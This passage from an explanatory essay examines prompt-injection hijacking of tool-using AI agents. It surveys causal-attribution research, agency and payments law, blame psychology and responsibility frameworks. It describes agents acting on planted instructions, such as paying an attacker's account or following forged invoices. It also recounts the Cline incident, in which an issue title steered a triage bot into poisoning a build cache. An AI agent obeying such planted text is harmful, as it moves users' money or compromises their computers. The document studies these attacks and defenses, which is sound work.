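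The runs with agreeing text are the closest to a live test of case 6. Without AttriGuard, agents achieved the authorized result in 60 of 70 runs when outside text supported the request, compared with 41 when no text was added. Ahad and colleagues do not report whether this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a user sometimes gets what they asked for only because someone else also told the agent to do it. A record of successful payments would not show which ones depended on the added text.

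### Which step was the cause?

Even with a complete record of a run, several steps may qualify as the cause of an action. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, gives the example of a support agent that reads a planted instruction, decides to issue a refund, issues it and writes a polite confirmation. Shah argues that the refund call only carries out the decision made in the step before, so blaming the call would lead a developer to fix the wrong thing.

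Shah's method goes back to one step, has the agent choose again, and runs the rest of the task many times. If the bad outcome becomes less common, the step mattered. However, a new choice at one step also changes everything the agent does afterwards, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore selects the latest step at which choosing again still makes a clear difference, because the outcome is already settled after that.

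Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, shows that an equally reasonable method can give a different answer from Shah's rule. He built an artificial chain of four steps. One step retrieves a value, a later step usually acts on it, and the other two have no effect on the outcome. He changed one step at a time, keeping the randomness in every later choice the same as in the original run. By this measure, the retrieval was the most important step in 52 of 60 runs. In all 60, Shah's rule selected the step that acts on the value.

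Shah's rule finds the step where the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure finds the step that changed the outcome. Mahale does not conclude that either method is wrong. In case 3, one investigator could reasonably name the step where the agent settled on paying Mallory, and another could name the step that brought in the planted text.

An effect of zero does not show that a step had no influence, either. The retrieval in Mahale's chain influenced the outcome both directly and through the later step. In about one run in ten, these two influences cancelled exactly, so the retrieval appeared to have had no effect.

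### Facts, commands and the right kind of cause

Philosophers have struggled to define causing an action "in the right way" without relying on the idea of intentional action. He et al. face a similar difficulty. They define an observation-driven call as one that needs more outside influence than the user's task *warrants*. What a task warrants depends on what the user has allowed, so their definition of the wrong kind of cause already includes authorization.

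Their rewriting step can be read as proposing that outside text influences an action in the right way when it supplies facts but not commands. This works well for cases 2 and 3. But users sometimes want an agent to follow a stranger's commands, such as the steps of a recipe, and no user wants an agent to act on a forged account number, even though it is a claim of fact. The difference between facts and commands is therefore a useful but imperfect guide to what a user has allowed.

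CausalArmor is less help in working out what the right way is, because it compares only amounts of influence. The audit shows that this is not enough, because software can't detect that a bank's reply adds nothing to the user's decisions unless it has information about which choices the user had already made.

### What a better test would hold fixed

The audit suggests that a score meant to measure authorization should stay the same when only the source of a legitimate fact changes, and should change when only the user's permission does. Ahad and colleagues tested the first requirement directly, but their unauthorized case changed the recipient as well as the permission. A stricter test of the second would keep the payment to Mallory and all the outside text the same, and vary only whether the user had asked for that payment.

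Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, made a similar comparison inside the model. They kept the words of a command the same and varied whether the user wanted the model to carry it out or only summarise it. They varied the formatting separately, so that probes could not rely on quotation marks to distinguish the two situations. Probes on two small models distinguished them with scores of about 0.92, compared with 0.5 expected from guessing.

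To test whether a model acts on this information, Yu and colleagues replaced the part of one model's internal state that carried the distinction with the same part from another prompt. This never changed which tool the model chose when they did it in the middle layers, but it changed the choice 82 to 98 percent of the time in later layers. Edits that worked for one source of outside text, such as chat messages, worked poorly for others. A monitor that reads such a signal might therefore show how the model has classified a command, but not whether that classification will determine what the model does.

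*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* proposes a different test, SARA, which separates what caused an action from whether it was authorized. In its main example, a user asks an agent to find a quarterly report and send it to Alice. A search result may supply the file's identifier, which fills in a detail of what the user has authorized. If the same result contains an instruction to send a copy to someone else, following it would expand the authorization. The identifier and the instruction both influence the agent, but SARA is designed to allow only the identifier to do so.

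The defense first turns the user's request into a list of permitted operations, recipients and other limits. A language model then checks each tool result for anything that urges an action, malicious or not. Once it finds something, every later action with real effects must pass a review, which checks that the action fits the user's goal, follows from earlier authorized steps and has independent support for each of its arguments. A value that first appeared in an outsider's request does not gain support just because it reappears later.

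In SARA's four main tests, at most 0.63 percent of attacks succeeded, but the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed fell by 6 to 12 percentage points. With GPT-4o-mini on AgentDojo, removing only the check on arguments raised attackers' success rate from 0.06 to 2.5 percent, and removing only the record of which text had urged an action raised it to 3.4 percent. The evidence about causes was therefore useful as a reason to look more closely, even though it did not decide whether to allow the action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* similarly argues that limits on authority deal with only part of the problem unless a system also tracks outside influence.

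SARA would allow the payment in case 6 if the user had given Alice's account number, because the user's own words would support every detail, even though a stranger had also ordered the payment. If the user had left the number out and it first appeared in the stranger's order, SARA could refuse a correct payment, even after the bank had confirmed the number. SARA is not designed to protect users from plain false data, as in case 4, or from giving outside text unlimited control.

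That exclusion covers case 5. If the user had known about the outsider's line and approved of it, the agent would have received the same request and the same list, so no rerun of the agent can distinguish the two situations. AttriGuard and CausalArmor change what the agent reads, but Lumer's test for deviant chains would require changing what the user knew beforehand.

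## Who answers for what a hijacked agent does

Someone has to bear the loss when an agent pays Mallory, even if nobody can work out why the agent paid her. The law often puts such losses on people who never intended them. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, for example, the driver's employer usually has to compensate the cyclist. Whether a principal must pay for an action is therefore a separate question from whether the action carried out the principal's intention. Liability can also depend on whether the principal's dispute is with a bank, a software company or an injured stranger.

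### Authority in the law of agency

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised the US rules on people who act for others in its Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006). Under these rules, an agent has *actual authority* to do something if the agent reasonably believes, because of what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants it done. Part of that authority is usually *implied*. A bookkeeper told to pay her employer's monthly bills may also look up the account numbers, because she can't pay the bills without them.

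An agent has *apparent authority* when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe the agent is authorized to act. If a firm puts a bookkeeper in charge of its account, her payments can bind the firm even if it has privately told her not to pay anyone new.

Suppose a human bookkeeper handled the payments to Alice. Looking up the number in case 2 would be within the bookkeeper's implied authority. In case 3, someone forges a message from her employer telling her to pay Mallory. She may believe it, but her belief doesn't come from anything her employer said or did, so she has no actual authority to make the payment. The employer may still lose the money, because the bank could reasonably rely on the access the employer had given her.

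The bookkeeper has a better defence in the other two cases. Her employer left her to find Alice's number, so a court could decide that she had authority to rely on a convincing invoice. In case 5, her employer told her to do everything on the list. If the extra line didn't look suspicious, she could reasonably believe that her employer wanted Mallory paid. Actual authority depends on how the agent reasonably understood the principal, so it can cover a payment that breaks a limit the principal never mentioned.

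When an employee injures an outsider, courts ask whether the employee was acting within the scope of employment. That scope includes assigned work but not an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. This rule is much like the view that an agent's aim decides whether it is still acting on its principal's intent.

The comparison between software and a legal agent fails because a legal agent has to be a person, which can include a company. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and is an instrument of the person who uses it. A program also has no money to pay damages and owes its user no legal duties. It is also unclear what a program's "reasonable belief" would be. A court could ask how a sensible person would have read the same text, but few would mistake a sentence on a web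 page for a message from their employer.

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, argues that agency law handles AI deployment cleanly. He cites *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about software that screens job applicants, as a case where a court held a company liable as a principal. But the 2024 ruling only let the case continue, on the theory that Workday, which makes the software, might be an agent of the employers who used it. The possible agent was a company, so the court did not have to treat a program as an agent.

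### Electronic agents

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Two such programs can form a contract even if nobody knows its terms. According to the official commentary, such a program is a tool of the person who uses it, and people are generally responsible for the results of using their tools.

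The Act attributes an electronic record to a person only "if it was the act of the person", and leaves the parties to prove that from the circumstances, so an agent's payment is not automatically the user's own act. Similarly, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 stops courts from rejecting a contract merely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Both laws depend on courts having some way to decide whose act it was. They were written for programs such as automatic ordering systems, which strangers could not redirect with persuasive text.

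The 1999 Act also gives people some relief from mistakes, mainly those an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's program. For example, a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 can cancel the order if the shop's system offered no chance to correct the error. The Act does not obviously help a user whose own agent made the mistake.

### Did Mallory receive an unauthorized transfer?

For a consumer in the United States, the most practical question is whether the payment was an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer". Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, limits what consumers can lose from such transfers. The limit for a stolen card is 50 dollars if the consumer reports the theft within two business days, and it rises with delay (Benton 2025, *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*). These limits don't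 cover authorized transfers, and business accounts come under other rules.

Federal regulations, as published in the eCFR, define an unauthorized transfer as one "initiated by a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and from which the consumer receives no benefit. A transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer "furnished the access device" to the person who initiated it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau defines an access device as a card, code or other means of reaching the account, so a password that lets an agent send money would normally qualify.

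The exception gives the bank a strong argument. Under the official comments on the regulation, a consumer who gives access to a relative or co-worker is fully liable, until the bank has been notified, if that person exceeds the authority given. The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI in its advice to clients, *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It considers disputes between users and banks largely settled. In its view, users who hand over their credentials are responsible for what follows, unless they had withdrawn permission or the bank broke its own security procedures.

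The consumer can reply that the exception covers a *person*, which the regulation defines as a human being or an organisation, and that software is neither. The bank might then say that the consumer gave access to the company that runs the agent, or made the transfer personally, using the agent as a tool. Either answer would defeat the claim, but both assume that the attacker did not initiate the transfer.

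If a consumer lends a debit card to a housemate and a thief steals it, the thief's withdrawals are unauthorized because the consumer never gave the thief the card. But if the thief lies to the housemate and the housemate sends the money, the exception applies because someone with permitted access initiated the transfer. The result in case 3 therefore depends on whether a hijacked agent is more like the card or the housemate. The definition of a person supports treating the agent like the card, but the attack is more like the lie to the housemate, since the attacker never obtained the password and had to get the agent to use it.

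CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* treat a transfer as unauthorized when a third party makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained by fraud. A consumer could argue that taking control of the agent amounts to the same thing. But the FAQ answer dates from December 2021, and it concerns criminals who use the credentials themselves.

The consumer's claim is strongest in case 3, where the attacker's text replaced the payee. It is much weaker in case 4, where the forger supplied a false fact and left the consumer's side to make the transfer. A consumer who personally paid a forged invoice would normally have authorized the payment, even though it was obtained unfairly, and using an agent to pay it does not obviously improve the claim.

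In case 5 the consumer did tell the agent to follow the list, which helps the bank. The consumer would have to show that the outsider initiated the payment by adding a line, and that the instruction gave the outsider no authority to do so. The bank cannot win just by showing that the consumer should have checked the list, because under Regulation E a consumer's carelessness does not raise the limits on liability. Carelessness does not amount to authorization, although the evidence for the two may look similar.

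The claim would fail in case 6 because Alice's payment settles a debt, which benefits the consumer. A user who got exactly the payment they requested would rarely complain anyway.

### What banks and regulators have said

Banks have begun to answer these questions in their contracts. The version of Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May treats all actions by a customer's human delegates as authorized, "including those you did not want or intend". In November the bank added a section on AI agents. According to Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), the bank may treat requests sent through a third party's AI tool as if they came directly from the customer.

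Faisal (2026), in *Wells Fargo's New Rule*, quotes stronger language from the new section, under which an agent's instructions count as "initiated and authorized directly by you, without further verification". Initiation and authorization are the two points most in dispute under Regulation E. However, customers cannot sign away their rights under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, so if a hijacked payment is unauthorized under the Act, the bank cannot make it authorized by contract. The clause may still influence a court if the Act leaves the matter open.

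Other lawyers think banks are more exposed than Goodwin suggests. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes, and points out that banks must also correct "incorrect" transfers. That duty probably does not cover the payment cases, since the bank sent the right sum to the account the agent specified.

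A white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association says it is uncertain how existing consumer protections apply to payments made by agents. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect lawsuits and that major banks are trying to keep agents out of customers' accounts. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided the question. That month, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses from AI agents to their customers.

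### The attacker and the innocent agent

The attacker's responsibility is easier to establish. Criminal lawyers call a person an innocent agent if someone else uses them to commit a crime without their knowledge. The person who used them is then guilty of committing the crime, not merely of encouraging it. In the 1840 English case *R v Michael*, a woman who wanted her baby dead gave the baby's nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse decided the baby didn't need any and left the bottle on a mantelpiece. The nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld the mother's conviction for murder.

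The American Model Penal Code has a similar rule for anyone who deliberately causes "an innocent or irresponsible person" to do the prohibited act. The rule does not literally fit an AI agent, which is not a person, but prosecutors hardly need it because they can treat the agent as the attacker's instrument. A federal statute also covers anyone who willfully causes an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. If the agent in case 4 shows the user the forged account number and the user approves the payment, the user is an innocent agent in the ordinary sense.

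The doctrine requires a guilty intention, so it doesn't cover everyone whose text changes what an agent does. If a site owner asks AI systems to mention a special offer and one agent misunderstands and buys something, the site owner has not committed theft. Convicting an attacker also doesn't return the money, and the doctrine doesn't settle who bears the loss if nobody can find the attacker.

*R v Michael* also involves a deviant causal chain, since the mother had planned for the nurse to give the dose. Legal systems have no settled rule about how closely events must follow the plan. Bernstein explains that courts generally begin by checking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act (the "but-for" test). A bad plan that succeeds by accident can pass this test, so a court may class it as a completed crime when it seems more like an attempt.

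Bernstein objects to requiring that the crime happen in a non-deviant way, because the requirement would excuse some people who deserve punishment, such as a killer whose bullet hits the victim only after bouncing off marble. It would also invite defendants to say they hadn't meant it to happen like that, and courts have little direct evidence of how detailed someone's intention was.

A planted instruction could also take a route the attacker didn't expect. Suppose the first agent to read it ignores it but copies it into a summary, and a second agent reads the summary and pays Mallory. The unexpected route would be a poor excuse. People who leave instructions on a public page usually don't know which agent will read them, so their plan covers almost any route that gets the money into their account. An attacker who targeted one particular agent would have a slightly better argument, though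 the killer's ricochet suggests that it should still fail.

### How people assign blame

Courts and companies also have to deal with ordinary opinions about blame, which depend on more than cause and intention. In 2003, Pizarro, Uhlmann and Bloom reported four experiments in which people gave less blame, or less praise, when an intended result came about in an unusual way. This would reduce the blame given to an attacker whose text achieved its aim in an unusual way, and the credit given to anyone whose good intention was fulfilled by luck.

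In *Culpable Control and Causal Deviance*, Alicke and Rose use "causal deviance" more broadly, for any sequence of events that departs from what someone expected or wanted. They argue that people who disapprove of someone tend to see that person as more of a cause of the harm, which then seems to justify the blame.

In one of their experiments, a man on his way to see his dying mother stopped and arrived too late. He stopped either to help accident victims or to sell drugs to a friend, and both stops took the same amount of time. Some participants learned that he would have been too late anyway. This made no difference to how participants judged the man who had helped, but they saw the drug dealer as more of a cause, and blamed him more, when he would otherwise have arrived in time.

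People might likewise blame a user more for the same hijacking if the user had given the agent access to a bank account to gamble rather than to pay a nurse. This is a prediction, because no experiment in the paper involves AI. Alicke and Rose expect the bias to be strongest when the evidence about control is ambiguous and weakest when it is clear. In one study, the shooting victim's character stopped affecting judgments of the gunman once participants learned that a blood vessel in the victim's brain had burst at almost the same moment. Evidence about a hijacking is often ambiguous, so people have room to blame whoever they already disliked.

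Alicke and Rose also describe research by Woolfolk, Doris and Darley on a man forced at gunpoint to shoot his wife's lover. Participants held him more responsible if he had wanted the lover dead. Case 6 is a harmless version of the same situation, because the user wanted Alice to get the money but somebody else's order caused the payment. Ordinary people may well credit the user with a payment that a causal theorist would hesitate to call intentional.

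### Developers, deployers and users

If nobody can find the attacker, the loss has to fall on someone who did not want it. Hilbert's article, published in the journal PNAS at the end of October 2026, proposes dividing responsibility according to the choices that people made when they built and used the system. He starts from the fact that every machine-learning system is trained towards an objective that some human chose. He then distinguishes five layers:

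- the choice of objective
- training, including the data and human feedback
- deployment, which includes the system's instructions, safeguards and intended audience
- the user's requests
- supervision after release

The developer controls the first two, and the deploying company controls the third. Users make the requests and share the duty of supervision with whoever operates the system.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The maker of a fair die chooses which rolls are possible and how likely they are, but not any particular roll. In his view, a developer should answer for foreseeable *kinds* of harm even though it could not have predicted the exact output. He then asks whether each party made a relevant choice on purpose, whether that choice caused a harm the party could have foreseen, and how large the party's share of responsibility is. The more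 specifically a party intended the harmful result, the greater its share.

In case 3, the attacker wanted this payment and is most to blame. The company that deployed the agent decided whether it could pay strangers without asking. The developer released a model knowing that some planted instructions would work. The user may have been careless about how much money the agent could reach. Hilbert says that prompt injection could shift responsibility towards "the user or intermediary", while companies remain liable if their safeguards were inadequate. The layers have no obvious place for an outsider who writes to the agent, which is a serious gap in cases of hijacking. It would be unfair to count the attacker's text as part of the user's request.

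Tracing a system back to human choices does not show that those choices were wrong. Car designers, for example, know that some drivers will crash. Hilbert asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Such designs exist for agents that could be hijacked, but some, such as CaMeL, complete fewer ordinary tasks. A court would have to decide whether a company acted unreasonably in choosing the more useful agent, and the answer should depend on what the agent could do. The choice is easier to defend for a recipe assistant than for an agent that controls a bank account.

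Foreseeability also complicates negligence cases. Bernstein gives the example of a child who notices rusted rollercoaster tracks, runs to warn someone, trips and dies. The owner's neglect caused her death, but he is not legally responsible because nobody could have foreseen that she would die in this way. Courts don't apply this rule consistently. In *Bunting v. Hogsett*, a train driver jumped from his engine before a collision, the crash restarted the engine, and it later hit and injured the plaintiff. The Pennsylvania Supreme Court ruled for the plaintiff even though this chain of events was hard to foresee. Companies that deploy agents will struggle to argue that a hijacking was unforeseeable. They publish tests of whether planted text can make an agent send money to a thief, so they can foresee both that this may happen and how.

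Another worry is that everyone involved in a long chain of tool calls can blame someone else. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that harm can come from a combination of individually authorized actions, and that text planted in an agent's memory may take effect weeks later, in an unrelated task. Only 16 of the survey's 116 papers concern governance and alignment, and Chu considers accountability severely under-studied.

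Hilbert acknowledges this gap in existing law and suggests borrowing from the rules on cleaning up hazardous waste. Each contributor would be liable for its share, and a contributor that thought its share was smaller would have to prove it. Where a model's inner workings make fault hard to prove, he proposes that courts presume a defect once the system has caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and let the company rebut the presumption. These rules would help in large cases but do little for someone who has lost 40 dollars, because a lawsuit costs far more than that. For small losses, the bank's duty to investigate a disputed transfer may matter more than the rules for dividing blame.

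### The Cline incident

A real hijacking in early 2026 shows how the claims can fit together. Cline, which makes an open-source coding assistant, used a bot running Anthropic's Claude to read and sort new issues (problem reports and requests) in its public code repository on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan discovered that the bot's instructions included the issue's title, so a stranger could write a title that got the bot to run software the stranger chose.

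The bot had no permission to publish new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the automated process that published them. An attacker could use the bot to fill the cache with altered files, wait for the publishing process to load them, and steal its credentials. Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January and published it on 9 February, after getting no answer. Cline then removed the bot's workflow.

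On 17 February someone used a publishing token that still worked to release an unauthorized version of Cline's command-line tool. That version installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent, on the computers of people who updated. The release stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times. According to Khan, another person had found his test of the attack and used it on Cline.

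Cline was the bot's principal and did not intend any of this. The attacker did, and is the most culpable. But Cline let a bot that could run commands read text from strangers, left it a path to Cline's publishing credentials, and had received a warning weeks earlier. On Hilbert's approach, Cline's responsibility comes from deploying the bot and supervising it after release. Claude's developer has at most a smaller share of the responsibility, because Cline chose what the bot could read and do. The people who installed the update had no reason to suspect an official package.

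The chain ran from an issue title through a bot, a cache, a publishing process and a software registry to thousands of computers. People were still responsible for the outcome, because a few identifiable decisions had connected these steps. But working out who was responsible required knowing how the steps were connected, which the people using those computers could not see.

### The records each claim needs

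Every way of allocating the loss depends on evidence about who asked for the action, what they approved and what the agent read. Different disputes need different parts of it:

| Dispute | Who asked | What was approved | What the agent read |
|---|---|---|---|
| User against bank | Who had access to the account, and whether the user had told the bank to end it | The payee and amount, if the user set them | The text that supplied the payee, to support a claim that a stranger initiated the transfer |
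| User against the company running the agent | The user's full request | Spending limits, and any confirmation the user saw | Every tool result before the payment |
| Injured outsider against the deployer or developer | Who was able to send text to the agent | The permissions that the deployer set | The planted text, the model version and earlier warnings about such attacks |
| Prosecution of the attacker | The account or server that the text came from | Evidence that the victim had not agreed | An exact copy of the text as the agent received it |

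No single party holds all of this evidence. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a bank may see what a shopping agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorized. This is a problem for banks because the Electronic Fund Transfer Act makes them prove that a disputed transfer was authorized. The company that runs the agent often has the missing evidence, but its logs may also contain the user's private email, and it has little reason to volunteer records that could make it liable.

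In case 5, even a complete log of the agent's work would not show that somebody else had written "pay Mallory", because the agent received one list and every line of it looked like the user's. Only the file's edit history could show that.
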